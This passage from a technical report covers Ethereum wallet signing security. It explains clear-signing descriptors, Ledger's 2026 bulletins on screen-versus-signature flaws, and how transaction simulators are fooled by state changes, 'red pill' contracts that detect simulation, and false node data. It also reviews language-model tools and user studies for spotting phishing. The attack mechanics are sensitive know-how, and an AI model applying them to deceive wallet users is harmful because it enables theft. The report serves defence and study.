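| Injected text | A value contains words that change the meaning of the sentence | Verified names, the same formatting as in a separate field, and access to the separate fields |
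| Overlong text | A very long value pushes the recipient off the screen | Separate fields, and tests with long values |
| Hijacked website | The page requests a signature for an unexpected contract or with altered values | Strict conditions in the context, and possibly a future link between websites and verified lists of contracts |

An attacker can inject misleading text through a token's name. Suppose the sentence is "Send {amount} to {recipient}" and the attacker creates a token with "to vitalik.eth" in its name. The wallet puts the name where the token's symbol belongs, so the user sees "Send 100 USDT to vitalik.eth to 0x123…". A hurried reader may stop at the first recipient. If the wallet lists the fields separately, the odd text stays next to the amount and the true address appears on its own line.

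The specification requires wallets to adopt some of these defences and only recommends others. A wallet must warn when it cannot verify outside information, and must never present untrusted information as verified. The specification recommends showing full addresses beside names. The registry defences are advice to whoever runs a registry, because the specification does not cover registry management.

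The hijacked website is the hardest case for clear signing. If an attacker replaces the shop's address with their own, the request still goes to the real USDT contract, so the context matches. The wallet correctly displays "Send 100 USDT to" followed by the attacker's address. Customers can detect the theft only if they know the shop's real address from another source.

### From Ledger's plugins to a shared registry

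Ledger's devices have always displayed simple payments in readable form. In 2021 the company added plugins, small programs on the device that each decode one application's transactions. These worked well, but someone who understood Ledger's hardware had to develop and maintain each one. Ledger then built a general parser that follows instructions from an outside file, so supporting a new application no longer required adding code to the device.

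Ledger started its Clear Signing Initiative in 2024 and released the first version of ERC-7730 in 2025. The company acknowledges that this version was too closely tied to its own products, which made it harder for other companies to adopt. It was also cumbersome for some uses. Supporting ERC-4626 vaults, a standard type of contract that invests pooled deposits, often took dozens of separate definitions. A working group within the Ethereum Foundation developed the second version, which added support for transactions across several blockchains and for encrypted values.

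On 12 May 2026, the Ethereum Foundation announced that its Trillion Dollar Security initiative would be the registry's neutral steward. The initiative hosts the infrastructure and has paid for software libraries that help wallet developers read descriptors. Ledger had a good reason to give up control of the registry, since its competitors had little incentive to depend on one it owned.

The current version of the format is 2.1.0. Version 1.0.0 is deprecated, and version 3 is being drafted. A wallet built for version 2.0 can process descriptors written for 2.1, but it must reject any whose version number starts with a different digit. This rule prevents a wallet from misreading a field whose meaning has changed, though users of outdated wallets may see raw data again.

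Ledger is the clearest example of adoption. In its announcement of the handover, Ledger says that its main wallet app, its multisig product for companies and its direct connection to applications already use clear signing. It says on its developer page that it protects millions of people, including users of partner wallets. The working group also includes MetaMask, Trezor, Keycard and Fireblocks, but membership does not mean that a company's wallet already displays descriptors. Even a wallet that supports the format shows raw data for a contract that nobody has described.

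### The data that changed during the review

Clear signing also requires the device to sign the same data that it displayed. In August 2026 Ledger disclosed that some of its applications had not guaranteed this for about a year. A Ledger device runs a separate application for each blockchain, and these applications share code for communicating with the computer. *Ledger Security Bulletin 023* (Ledger, 2026) traces the flaw to an August 2025 change to that code.

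After receiving a transaction, the Ethereum app stored its details in memory, displayed them and waited for the user's decision. Since the change, the shared code had accepted new commands during this wait. Each app was supposed to reject them itself, but if it failed to reject even one type of command, an attacker could alter the stored details after the user had read them.

The attacker first sent an honest-looking transaction for the user to review. During the review, they sent only the first piece of another command. Long commands arrive in pieces, and the application stored some values as soon as it received the first one. Because the new command never finished, it caused no error and did not change the screen. When the user pressed the button, the device signed the altered data.

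Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two events happens first. It allowed an attacker to substitute a different action for the one the user approved, and Ledger states that the user had no way to detect the substitution. To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to control the communication with the device, for example through malware, a malicious wallet program or a web page with permission to connect to it. The private keys stayed safe, and Ledger found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against its customers.

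Ledger fixed the problem in two stages. Version 1.22.2 of the Ethereum app, released on 13 August, checks for a pending review before accepting a command and again before signing. On 21 August, Ledger released a new version of the shared code, which refuses all further commands until the application has answered the current one. Ledger had written this broader fix on 8 June but left it out of the shared code release of 11 August.

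The public first heard about the flaw from another company, TestMachine, which published findings from its automated scanner, Azimuth, between about 21 and 23 August. Crowdfund Insider's *Crypto Hardware Wallet Firm Ledger Addresses Ethereum App Signing Flaw* (2026) reports the example of a user who approves a small transfer while the device signs an unlimited allowance for the attacker. A public demonstration used a Ledger Flex, and TestMachine believed four other models shared the code. TestMachine also criticised Ledger for not telling users why they needed the update. Ryder (2026), a rival wallet maker with an interest in the dispute, points out that the release notes for version 1.22.2 described the change only as "Security issues."

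Ledger's chief technology officer, Charles Guillemet, replied that the company's own security team had found the bug with AI tools and fixed it two weeks earlier. He accused TestMachine of "manufacturing fear for attention". TestMachine said it had contacted Ledger's bug bounty programme, which pays outside researchers for reports, but the two companies disagree about when and how. Ledger says TestMachine contacted the programme only after the update was out.

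Ledger's bulletin, published on 27 August, supports the main claims of both sides. It confirms that what the screen showed could differ from what was signed, as TestMachine had reported, and dates the first fix to before TestMachine's posts. Guillemet's defence does not address the complaint about communication. For two weeks, owners could install the update but were not told why it was urgent. But publishing the details at once would have helped attackers target people who had not yet updated.

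A second dispute began on the day of the bulletin. Lyon (2026), in *OneKey 'hacked' already-patched Ledger app*, reports that the founder of OneKey, a competing wallet maker, announced "We hacked ledger" after his security team reproduced the attack on version 1.22.1. He also told users that Ledger had already fixed the flaw. Guillemet called the work a "lab exercise" because it targeted an old version, but the test showed that the attack worked in practice on devices whose owners had not updated.

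### Two more gaps between screen and signature

Ledger published two further bulletins on the same day about flaws in the Ethereum app. One of the flaws depended on clear signing. When a transaction contains a list of operations, the device uses the descriptor to show each in turn. Ledger (2026) explains in *Ledger Security Bulletin 024* that the app read the length of the list as a 16-bit number but stored it in 8 bits, which hold values only up to 255. The app therefore treated a list of 257 operations as a list of one (257 − 256 = 1), and the device displayed only the last operation but signed all of them.

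Felipe Manzano of the security company Bitfinding reported the flaw and demonstrated it on a private copy of the network, where a contract accepted the resulting signature and carried out 256 operations that the device had never shown. Ledger considers a real attack difficult because many contracts reject such long lists and the target would need a suitable descriptor.

The other flaw involved the similarity between `transfer` and `approve`. When users swap one currency for another, they accept the terms in a separate Exchange app, and the Ethereum app then signs the payment without asking again. *Ledger Security Bulletin 025* (Ledger, 2026) reports that the Ethereum app checked the address and the amount but not the function, so it would sign an allowance in place of the payment without displaying anything. The damage was limited because only the swap provider could use the allowance, and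 only for the amount the user had already agreed to send.

Ledger had corrections for both flaws by May, but they did not reach users until late August:

| Flaw | Found or reported in 2026 | Correction ready | First corrected Ethereum app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data could change during the review | date not stated | 8 June, in the shared code | 1.22.2, 13 August |
| One operation shown out of 257 | 28 March | 5 May | 1.22.3, 25 August |
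| Allowance signed during a swap | 28 April | 25 May | 1.22.3, 25 August |

Guillemet's assurance that people with up-to-date software were protected was correct only for the race condition, because version 1.22.2, the newest release at the time, still contained the other two flaws. According to NewReleases' *github LedgerHQ/app-ethereum 1.22.3*, a copy of the release notes, the next version also fixed a fault that could make clear signing display incorrect values or ignore a descriptor's restrictions on a field.

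The 257-operation flaw was most dangerous for multisigs. An attacker who controlled the website the owners used could send the same long list of operations to each of them. Every owner with an affected Ledger device would see the same harmless operation, so checking on several devices would not reveal the other operations.

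## Running a transaction before signing it: simulation and its errors

A descriptor puts a call into words, while a simulation runs the contract's code to find out what the call does. This works because Ethereum contracts are deterministic, so a call always has the same result given the same ledger state and current block data. The wallet, or a service it uses, makes the call on a copy of the ledger, records what changes and discards the copy.

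Rabby, a browser wallet that shows such previews before each signature, advises users to compare them with the website's wording. If the site's button is labeled "Claim" but the preview shows a transfer out of the wallet, something is wrong. Unlike clear signing, this check works even for contracts for which nobody has written a description.

### From a call to "you send, you receive"

Suppose a user wants to swap 3,000 USDC for WETH and has already given the exchange an allowance. The exchange holds a pool of 3,000,000 USDC and 1,000 WETH. It keeps 0.3% of each payment as a fee and sets the price by a common rule, which keeps the product of the two reserves constant apart from the fee. After the fee, 2,991 USDC count towards the swap:

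```
WETH paid out = 1,000 × 2,991 / (3,000,000 + 2,991) = 0.9960
```

The wallet doesn't need this formula. It sends the proposed transaction to a node, a computer that stores the ledger's current state. The node starts from the state after the latest block and runs the transaction as though it came from the user's address. It skips the signature check, so it doesn't need the user's key.

During the run, the exchange calls the USDC contract to collect the payment and the WETH contract to pay the user. Each token contract changes the balances in its storage and emits a `Transfer` event, a log entry with the sender, the recipient and the amount. The simulator collects these events:

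| Token | From | To | Amount in the event | Decimals | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USDC | user | pool | 3,000,000,000 | 6 | 3,000 |
| WETH | pool | user | about 996,007,000,000,000,000 | 18 | 0.9960 |

For each token, the simulator then subtracts what left the user's account from what entered it. The wallet displays the result as "You send 3,000 USDC, you receive 0.996 WETH". If the exchange had collected 3,050 USDC and returned 50, the preview would be the same, because it shows only the net change.

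Events alone are not reliable evidence of a payment. *There Will Be Spam* (2026) describes transactions that emit a `Transfer` event without changing any balance. Phishers use them to place a lookalike address in a victim's transaction history, hoping the victim will copy it for the next payment. *Phantom Events* (2025) describes forged contracts that imitate a genuine contract's logs. A simulator should therefore check which contract emitted each event and compare balances before and after the call. It also has to recognise worthless tokens, since a counterfeit "USDT" can have real balances and accurate events.

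The last step is to compare the addresses and effects with known threats. When a user grants an allowance, Rabby warns if the spender is a personal account, if the contract is less than three days old, or if no other users have entrusted it with assets. For swaps, it checks for known scam tokens and for returns worth far less than the payment. These rules are easy to understand, but an attacker can avoid the age warning by waiting three days, and a legitimate new application will trigger it.

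### The node methods and where they run

Ethereum nodes offer several methods for running a call without recording it on the blockchain:

| Method | What it runs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| `eth_call` | one call | the function's return value or an error |
| `debug_traceCall` | one call | a trace of the internal calls, with events or storage changes if requested |
| `eth_simulateV1` | a sequence of calls | return values and events for each call, with ether transfers if requested |

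A wallet can use `eth_call` to learn whether a token transfer would succeed, but not which balances would change. According to Alchemy's *debug_traceCall* documentation, that method runs the same kind of call and returns its trace. The node software Geth has several tracers for this purpose. According to *Built-in tracers*, the call tracer can collect the events that each internal call emits, and the prestate tracer can list the changes the call would make to the ledger's state.

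Ethereum's *eth_simulateV1* method runs a sequence of calls, each starting from the state the previous one left, so a wallet can preview an approval together with the swap that depends on it. The method can also report ether transfers in the same form as token events, so the wallet does not have to find them in a trace. Callers can replace an account's balance, code or storage for the simulation, and set the block's time, number and other data.

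Some providers implement only part of the specification. According to Tenderly's documentation, the company's version of *eth_simulateV1* rejects requests for ether transfer logs. This version also does not check whether the sender has enough money for the transaction and its fee, so a simulation can succeed where the real transaction would fail.

Simulation usually runs outside the user's device. According to MetaMask's *What are transaction simulations?*, the wallet sends transactions to a central MetaMask server, which simulates them and returns the balance changes. Most users can turn this off for privacy, but they then lose the preview. A hardware wallet cannot easily run the simulation itself because it has no copy of the ledger. It can show the bytes it is about to sign, but it has to get a prediction of their effects from elsewhere.

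### Approvals that change no balance

An `approve` transaction shows the main weakness of balance previews, because it changes no balances apart from deducting the network fee. A simulator can detect the new allowance in the token contract's storage or events, but the wallet has to display it separately. *WalletProbe*, a 2025 study of browser wallets, found that some previews missed approvals.

Other harmful changes can leave every balance intact. A transaction might replace the code behind an account or give someone else the right to manage a contract. Consensys Diligence's *MetaMask Delegator Framework* (2024), an audit of contracts that can use balance checks to restrict a delegate's actions, urges users to be "extra cautious when relying only on the balance change".

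A permit is even harder to simulate because there is no transaction to run. Zengo's *Security vulnerability in popular web3 transaction simulation solutions* lists such offline signatures among the risks that ordinary simulation does not cover.

A wallet can instead simulate what the permit would allow. Suppose the visitor to the free-token site holds 5,000 USDC. The simulator calls the USDC contract's `permit` function with the values from the site's signature request, then calls `transferFrom` as the attacker to take the whole balance. The contract would normally reject the first call because the visitor has not signed yet, so the simulator temporarily replaces `ecrecover`, the built-in function that recovers a signer's address from a signature, with one that always returns the visitor's address. Both calls then succeed, and the wallet can warn that the signature would let the spender take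 5,000 USDC.

*eth_simulateV1*, a presentation by S1na, OlegJakuskin and colleagues, lists this "fake signing" of permits as a feature of the method. Fake signing shows how much a spender could take, but not whether the spender is a thief. An allowance for an honest exchange could produce the same warning, and most users would soon learn to ignore it. The wallet also has to guess which later calls to try, which is easy for a token allowance and much harder for an unfamiliar contract.

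### When the ledger changes after the preview

Even a correct simulation describes only the state from which it started. Suppose that, after the user sees the preview for the 3,000 USDC swap, someone else spends 150,000 USDC on WETH from the same pool. The pool then holds 3,150,000 USDC and about 952.5 WETH, and the user's swap pays:

```
952.5 × 2,991 / (3,150,000 + 2,991) = 0.9036 WETH
```

That is about 9% less than the preview showed, although nobody altered the transaction. Honest exchanges let the user set a minimum payout in the calldata, and they cancel the swap if the payout would fall below it.

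A malicious contract can deliberately create a much larger difference between the simulated and actual results. Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* reports a theft of 143.45 ETH, worth about $460,895, in January 2025. The victim visited a phishing site that offered a small "Claim", and the wallet's simulation showed the victim receiving a tiny amount of ether. The attackers then changed the contract's stored data. About 30 seconds later, the victim signed the transaction, and the contract emptied the wallet.

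A contract cannot withdraw ether from an ordinary personal account, so the transaction almost certainly carried the 143.45 ETH itself. During the simulation, the contract presumably returned the whole sum plus the tiny bonus, and the preview would have shown only the net gain, the bonus. If so, the balance preview hid the 143.45 ETH being sent, which a plain display of the transaction would have shown.

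Scam Sniffer recommends that wallets repeat the simulation before important actions, show the time and block number of the result, and warn when it is out of date. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so the preview in this theft was at least two blocks old. If the wallet had repeated the simulation when the victim pressed the button, it would have shown the loss.

Simulation would not help if the attacker changed the contract after the user signed. *WalletProbe* (2025) tested this possibility in a broader study of 39 browser wallet extensions. Its framework generates variations of the requests a website can make and checks what each wallet displays. Ten of the wallets had transaction simulators, and another transaction that ran before the user's could mislead all ten.

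In this attack, the attacker builds a contract with a stored setting. While the setting is on, the contract pays the user, and the wallet's simulation correctly predicts a profit. After the user signs, the attacker sends a transaction that turns the setting off, with a higher fee so that validators are likely to include it first. The user's transaction then runs as signed but loses money.

Wallets can make this kind of attack harder by hiding transactions until a block includes them. Consensys' *Smart Transactions launch on MetaMask to save users millions* (2024) announced such a service, which also simulates each transaction before sending it. Hiding transactions helps against bots that watch the public pool for profitable swaps. The operators of a phishing site don't need to watch the pool, because their site proposed the transaction and they can estimate when the user will sign. In the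 143.45 ETH theft, the attackers changed the contract before the victim had signed a transaction that a wallet could hide.

*WalletProbe*'s developers reported the problems they found, and wallet makers had fixed 26 of them by publication, though these included many kinds of flaw besides simulation errors. Improving the preview alone cannot rule out a change to the ledger after the simulation runs. MetaMask now offers an "Added protection" setting that makes a transaction fail if its real outcome does not match the simulation.

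### Contracts that recognise a simulation

A malicious contract can cause a simulator to show a misleading result, without changing any stored data, if it can detect that it is running in a simulation. Desktop malware has long used this technique, behaving harmlessly while a security program observes it in an isolated environment. The wallet maker Zengo applied the idea to transaction simulators and called it the "red pill" attack, after the pill in *The Matrix* that reveals the simulated world.

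Contracts can read certain facts about the block that contains their transaction. One is called `COINBASE`, the address that collects the block's fees, and has nothing to do with the company Coinbase. A simulated transaction is not in a real block, so some simulators simply set this address to zero. Tenderly's *How to Protect Wallet Users From the Red Pill Attack* gives a short example of a contract that exploits this:

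```
if (block.coinbase == address(0)) {
    return fakeResult();
}
return realResult();
```

Zengo demonstrated the attack on Coinbase's wallet, using Polygon, an Ethereum-compatible network. The preview showed the user receiving 0.016 WETH, worth about $30, in return for 0.1 MATIC, Polygon's currency at the time, worth about ten cents. The contract paid the WETH in the simulation, where it read a zero address, but on the real network it read a validator's address, kept the MATIC and paid nothing. Zengo concluded that users would have been better off without the simulation, because the false preview gave them a reason to sign.

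Almost every simulator that Zengo examined was vulnerable to some version of the attack. Most of the companies fixed their products quickly, and some paid Zengo a reward. The fix was to use realistic values, such as the fee address from the previous block and the gas price (the fee per unit of computation) that the user had chosen. Tenderly reports that its simulator never uses default values for these fields and lets wallets set them individually.

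*WalletProbe* later found that a contract could still use the gas price and the `COINBASE` address to deceive the simulators in MetaMask and Rabby. Both wallets have since fixed this.

Even with realistic values, a simulation differs from the real transaction, which has to run in a later block than the one the preview started from. A phishing site could write a time a few seconds ahead into the calldata, and its contract could pay users before that time and rob them afterwards. To detect this, a simulator would have to run the call again with later block times. MetaMask still warns that simulations are vulnerable to red pill attacks unless the blockchain enforces the predicted result. A contract could also fail deliberately when it detects a simulator. Rabby advises users not to force a transaction after a "Simulation Failed" message, although mainly because doing so would probably waste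 the fee.

These attacks require a contract that the attacker controls. Zengo argues that the greater danger comes from malicious websites that send requests to legitimate contracts, because those contracts already control the victim's tokens. If a phishing site requests a transfer of USDC, the attacker can't add a red pill to the USDC contract, so the contract behaves the same in the simulation as on the network. Simulation is therefore most dependable against direct theft of well-known tokens and least dependable when an unfamiliar contract offers money in return for ether.

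### A false simulator or a false screen

A simulator can apply every rule correctly and still give a false answer if it starts from false data. *Software Supply Chain Security of Web3* (Monperrus, 2025) points out that most applications rely on companies such as Infura and Alchemy for access to the blockchain instead of running their own nodes. A compromised node could report false balances or contract storage, and users would see nothing unusual.

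In April 2026, attackers used false node data to steal from KelpDAO, an issuer of tokens backed by ether. They fed the data to an automated verifier rather than a wallet. KelpDAO used a bridge, a system for moving tokens between blockchains, and relied on a single verifier run by LayerZero Labs to confirm each transfer. LayerZero reports that the attackers took control of nodes the verifier used. These nodes sent false data to the verifier but correct data to LayerZero's monitoring tools. The verifier approved a transfer that had never taken place, and the bridge released tokens worth about $292 million.

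The verifier also queried other nodes, which would have contradicted the false data. BlockSec's *Weekly Web3 Security Incident Roundup* (2026) explains that the attackers flooded those nodes with traffic until they stopped responding, and the verifier kept using the compromised ones. A wallet that asks several providers for a simulation could fail the same way. To benefit from the extra providers, it would have to withhold the preview when they disagree or when too few respond.

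Bad data from a server can also reach the signing screen without simulation. Electrum, a Bitcoin wallet, depends on servers for its transaction history. Onchain Diary's *Electrum 4.8.3* reports that a malicious server could replace a pending payment with a payment to itself. If the owner then raised the fee to speed up the payment, the wallet asked them to sign the replacement. Two users reported the problem, and one had lost money. On 24 October 2026, Electrum released a version that verifies signatures.

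An attacker who controls the wallet software, or the computer it runs on, can alter the approval screen without deceiving the simulator. Monperrus notes that popular wallets contain thousands of software packages from outside developers, and that malicious code in any of them could do this. In the 2024 theft from the lending service Radiant Capital, malware on signers' computers altered what they saw on the approval screen. A second simulation on the same computer offers little protection, because the malware can falsify that result too.

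### Risk warnings and explanations by language models

A user who sees a list of balance changes must still decide whether the transaction is suspicious. Researchers have tried to automate that judgement by giving simulation results to language models.

*DeepTx* (Liu, Li and Li, 2025) presents a system that simulates a transaction and collects four kinds of evidence: the internal calls, token movements and storage changes; anomalies in the fees and other circumstances; the website's JavaScript, where possible; and any matches for the addresses and domain in lists of known threats. Several language models then rate the transaction as safe, suspicious or malicious. If they disagree, the system shows each model the others' answers and has it rate the transaction again. After three rounds without agreement, the system takes a vote weighted by the models' stated confidence.

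Liu and colleagues tested DeepTx three times on 12 phishing transactions and two honest ones:

| Version | Precision (share of alarms that were correct) | Recall (share of phishing detected) |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds of evidence | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Without the website's code and threat lists | 0.92 | 0.22 |

The perfect precision means little because the test included only two honest transactions. A system that wrongly flagged half of all honest transactions would still have a one-in-four chance of correctly clearing both. The recall figure may also be inflated, because some of the phishing cases may already have been on DeepTx's threat lists. Seven of them came from Scam Sniffer's database and archived phishing sites, and the threat lists also use Scam Sniffer's data.

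The fall in recall from 0.89 to 0.22 is more informative. DeepTx missed almost four out of five attacks when it had little more than the simulation's results and the transaction's fees and timing. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the loss of evidence from the website, but they removed the threat lists at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the two. The result is plausible, because a transfer to a thief can have the same effects on the ledger as a transfer to a friend. The test used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones might do better, but they would face the same ambiguity.

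Another approach is to explain the transaction and let the user judge. *TxSum* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes MATEX, a system that explains a transaction using its trace, token transfers and balance changes. One language model looks for steps it cannot explain, a second searches for documentation about them, a third writes a summary, and a fourth compares the summary with the trace. For a transaction not yet on the blockchain, a simulator would have to supply the trace.

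Experts checked explanations of 187 complex transactions. About 75% of MATEX's explanations passed the test for accuracy on individual token movements, compared with 53% when a single model processed everything at once. MATEX sometimes left out small fees or approvals that did not appear in the trace. It took an average of 38.9 seconds on complex transactions, long enough for Ethereum to add about three blocks, so the blockchain's state could change before the user finished reading.

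Peng and colleagues also asked 20 active users whether they would sign five malicious and five honest transactions. Half saw only a standard website for inspecting transactions, and half also saw MATEX's explanations:

| | Without MATEX | With MATEX |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious transactions rejected | 36% | 88% |
| Main threat correctly identified | 28% | 72% |
| Honest transactions rejected | 12% | 8% |

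The improvement on malicious transactions was large and did not depend on any single participant or transaction. But the comparison group did not have an ordinary wallet preview with warnings, so the study doesn't show how much MATEX would add to one. Participants also knew they were in a study, and half the transactions they saw were attacks.

Attacks are much rarer in daily use than in the study. If one request in 1,000 were malicious, 10,000 requests would include 10 attacks. At the study's error rates, users with MATEX would reject about 9 of those attacks and about 800 honest transactions. People would probably reject fewer honest requests when using their own wallets for a purpose they had chosen. But an automated warning with an 8% false alarm rate would still interrupt an active user every week or two, and almost all of those warnings would be wrong. Rabby disables the signing button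 when it detects a risk, but users can restore it by clicking "Ignore All", and those who saw frequent false alarms would learn to do so.

### Combining a simulation with a description

A description of the call comes from its data, while a simulation shows what the code did under particular conditions. Each can reveal things that the other hides:

| Request | Description of the call | Simulation |
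|---|---|---|
| Swap with a minimum payout | at least 0.991 WETH for 3,000 USDC | 0.996 WETH at the current price |
| Hostile function named `claimReward` | "Claim reward" | tokens leave the account, unless the contract deceives the simulator |
| Spoofed claim | carries 143.45 ETH | a tiny receipt |
| Unlimited allowance | the spender and the unlimited amount | no change in balance |

The spoofed claim is the best argument for showing both the signed transaction and the simulated result. The attacker could not change the amount of ether after signing because it was part of the signed transaction, but the amount the contract would return was only a prediction. A wallet that displayed "You send 143.45 ETH; the contract is expected to return it" would have given the victim a much better chance of noticing the danger.

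Software can also check a transaction's description against a simulation for contradictions. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mind the Gap* for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups whose members vote on proposals that smart contracts then carry out. Most voters read a proposal's description rather than its code, so an attacker can describe a routine change but include an instruction in the code that takes the group's money.

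Their system studies a DAO's past transactions to learn how it submits, approves and executes proposals. It then simulates all these steps for a new proposal while members can still object. For each action in the resulting trace, a language model has to find a passage in the proposal's description that justifies it. If the model finds none, the system raises an alarm. This worked much better than asking the model whether the description and the trace matched overall.

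Cai and colleagues report a precision of 81.7% and a recall of 98.3%, so the system found nearly every mismatch, but about one in five of its alarms was false. Simulation succeeded for 89.3% of the executed proposals in the study, and the rest went unchecked. Among more than 10,000 past proposals, the researchers identified 69 with clear malicious intent, and the projects concerned have confirmed nine of them. Another 475 had careless or incomplete descriptions.

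In tests, the system also stopped about 80% of attempts by attackers who had partial knowledge of how it worked and rewrote their descriptions to evade it. Attackers could use a vague phrase such as "necessary treasury operations" to make almost any payment seem justified, so the system rejects passages that are too broad or do not fit the proposal's stated purpose.

A wallet could apply the same method to the website that makes a request, comparing the site's text with the simulated result. For a phishing victim, that text serves the same purpose as the proposal's description, and a page that offers free tokens contains nothing to justify an unlimited allowance. The comparison would be less useful when an attacker has changed only the recipient on a genuine shop's page, because the text and the simulation would both still show a payment of 100 USDT.

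## Whether clearer prompts lead people to reject bad requests

Descriptions, simulations and risk warnings protect a wallet's owner only if they change what the owner signs. Qin and Duan tested this most directly. They first studied how people read ordinary wallet prompts, then compared a screen modelled on MetaMask's with one that added explanations and risk colours.

### How people read ordinary prompts

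In a 50-person survey, most people said they checked the amount and the recipient, but few said they checked the fee, the network or the expiry date. They rated expiry dates easier to understand than allowance limits, network identifiers or function names, so difficulty doesn't explain why so few checked the expiry date.

When asked what they trusted, 64% of respondents named a familiar wallet interface or a well-known application, while only 32% relied on contract data they could verify. Familiarity is poor evidence of safety because a phishing site usually imitates a known application, and its request appears in the victim's own wallet.

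In a second study, 30 people looked at eight simulated MetaMask screens and decided whether to sign each request. They also rated its risk and their confidence in the decision from 1 to 5:

| Request | Signed | Perceived risk | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on a proposal | 70.0% | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Create an NFT | 60.0% | 2.87 | 3.60 |
| Log in to OpenSea, an NFT marketplace | 46.7% | 3.27 | 4.07 |
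| Limited allowance | 43.3% | 2.93 | 3.97 |
| Suspicious contract | 43.3% | 2.90 | 3.77 |
| Unlimited allowance | 40.0% | 4.33 | 3.93 |
| Phishing message | 40.0% | 3.10 | 3.80 |
| Transfer to another blockchain | 23.3% | 3.38 | 4.00 |

The 30 participants could barely tell good requests from bad ones. Fourteen signed the genuine login and 12 signed the phishing message, and they were almost equally confident in both cases. They refused an ordinary transfer through a bridge more often than any other request.

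Many participants signed the unlimited allowance even though they had noticed the danger. Participants gave it by far the highest risk rating, but 12 of them signed it, only one fewer than signed the limited allowance.

### The experiment with explanations and colours

For the main experiment, Qin and Duan recruited 128 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All had used a wallet with blockchain applications. Half saw a copy of MetaMask's screen. The other half saw the same screen with an added panel that stated the request's purpose in a sentence, highlighted important fields and gave a risk rating in green, yellow or red. Everyone judged six requests in random order in a simulator that used no real money.

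| Request | Risk, as experts rated it | Signed with the MetaMask-like screen | Signed with explanations and colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSea login | low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create an NFT | low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote on a proposal | medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Bridge transfer | medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Unlimited allowance | high | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | high | 32.7% | 17.7% |

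Average accuracy, the share of decisions that matched the experts' ratings, rose from 67.9% to 84.2%. The new screen made people more willing to sign harmless requests and less willing to sign dangerous ones, so it did more than make them wary of signing in general. Participants' average rating of the task's mental demand also fell, from 67.8 to 42.6 out of 100.

The bridge transfer is the exception. Nothing in the scenario suggested fraud, but the share of people who signed it fell by 22 percentage points. Several participants complained that a "medium" rating came without a reason, and the unexplained warning may have discouraged them from signing. This result does not fit Qin and Duan's conclusion that the screen improved judgement "without inflating caution".

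### How far to trust the numbers

The paper is inconsistent about how many people it analysed. It reports 64 in each group, but the percentages in its results table fit groups of 52 and 51. One of its statistical tests also gives a total of 103, and the paper does not explain why 25 people are missing.

In the smaller groups, 17 of 52 people signed the phishing request on the ordinary screen and 9 of 51 signed it on the new one. If the two screens worked equally well, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The figure is about 2% for the legitimate bridge transfer and 0.1% for the unlimited allowance. The evidence that the new screen deterred people from signing is therefore stronger for the bridge transfer than for the phishing request.

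The accuracy figures are also hard to reproduce. Counting only the low-risk and high-risk requests gives 62.5% and 87.8%, while treating the medium-risk ones as safe gives 65.4% and 78.1%. Accuracy is higher with the new screen in both calculations, but neither matches the published averages. According to the text, both groups were above 85% on low-risk and medium-risk requests, but in the table only 61.5% of the first group signed the login.

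Other details conflict too. One passage assigns the fall from 32.7% to 17.7% to a request about delegation or voting, but the table and a later passage assign it to phishing. The text gives average completion times of 46.8 seconds for the ordinary screen and 53.6 seconds for the new one, but the table shows a gap of less than one second. These look like editing errors, but they make it risky to rely on any single figure.

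A larger problem is that the panel introduced explanations and colours together. In their written comments, 48 participants mentioned the risk labels or colours and only 12 mentioned the explanations. People don't always know what influenced them, but the colours may account for most of the effect. If so, the result may not carry over to ERC-7730, whose descriptors supply a readable sentence but no verdict on whether to sign.

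The labels also appear to have been right every time. People who obeyed them would have scored well on the low-risk and high-risk requests without understanding the requests. A real wallet will sometimes put a green label on a theft, and the experiment didn't test how people respond when that happens. One participant worried about this: "If it ever got something wrong, that would be worse than no explanation."

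Finally, participants lost nothing by refusing a request. More than a third of those with the ordinary screen refused to log in to OpenSea, which people who had gone to the site to use it would rarely do. The study is decent evidence that a good panel helps attentive people tell good requests from bad ones, but much weaker evidence about how many thefts it would prevent.

### The same rates when attacks are rare

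A third of the requests in the experiment were high-risk. Suppose instead that only 10 requests in 10,000 are phishing, and that people sign and refuse at the rates Qin and Duan measured. With the ordinary screen they would sign 3.3 of the 10 phishing requests, and with the new one 1.8. The number of harmless requests they refuse depends heavily on what those requests look like:

| If the 9,990 harmless requests resemble | Refused with the ordinary screen | Refused with the new screen |
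|---|---|---|
| the login | 3,850 | 1,370 |
| the bridge transfer | 2,690 | 4,900 |
| an equal mix of the login, NFT, vote and bridge | 3,460 | 2,600 |

The new screen prevents about 1.5 thefts in every row. It also reduces needless refusals by about 2,500 if most requests are like logins, but increases them by about 2,200 if most are like bridge transfers. Even in the most favourable case, only about one refusal in 170 stops a theft.

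These totals don't predict what people would do at home, where they want their transactions to go through. They would refuse fewer harmless requests there, but would probably sign more phishing requests too.

In this example, preventing 1.5 thefts saves users about $1,200, or 12 cents per request, at the average loss of $790 that Scam Sniffer reported for 2025. A warning that makes users abandon many good transactions could easily cost them more than that.

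### Other experiments on wallet prompts

Peng and colleagues tested the explanation system MATEX and found an effect in the same direction as Qin and Duan's, but larger. Their malicious examples came from real thefts, including the 2021 attack on the investment service BadgerDAO and a 2022 phishing campaign against OpenSea's users. Participants with MATEX often named the specific danger, such as an unlimited allowance to a particular address, while those without it tended to write remarks like "looks sketchy". This suggests that the MATEX group had read the explanations and was not just reacting to a warning.

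The same 20 people also answered questions about the purpose, actions and main risk of nine transactions. On the most complex ones, they answered 35.3% correctly with only a standard inspection website and 76.5% with MATEX. These percentages fit 17 participants better than 20, so this study also has a problem with its counts.

Chen, Lougaris and colleagues (2026), in *When Friction Helps*, asked whether a prompt is useful even when it offers no advice. Experienced wallet users played Connect Four against a computer, with each move recorded on the Sui blockchain. In some games they had to confirm every move in their wallet, and in others the software signed for them. The 109 participants preferred automatic signing, found it less frustrating and believed they played better with it.

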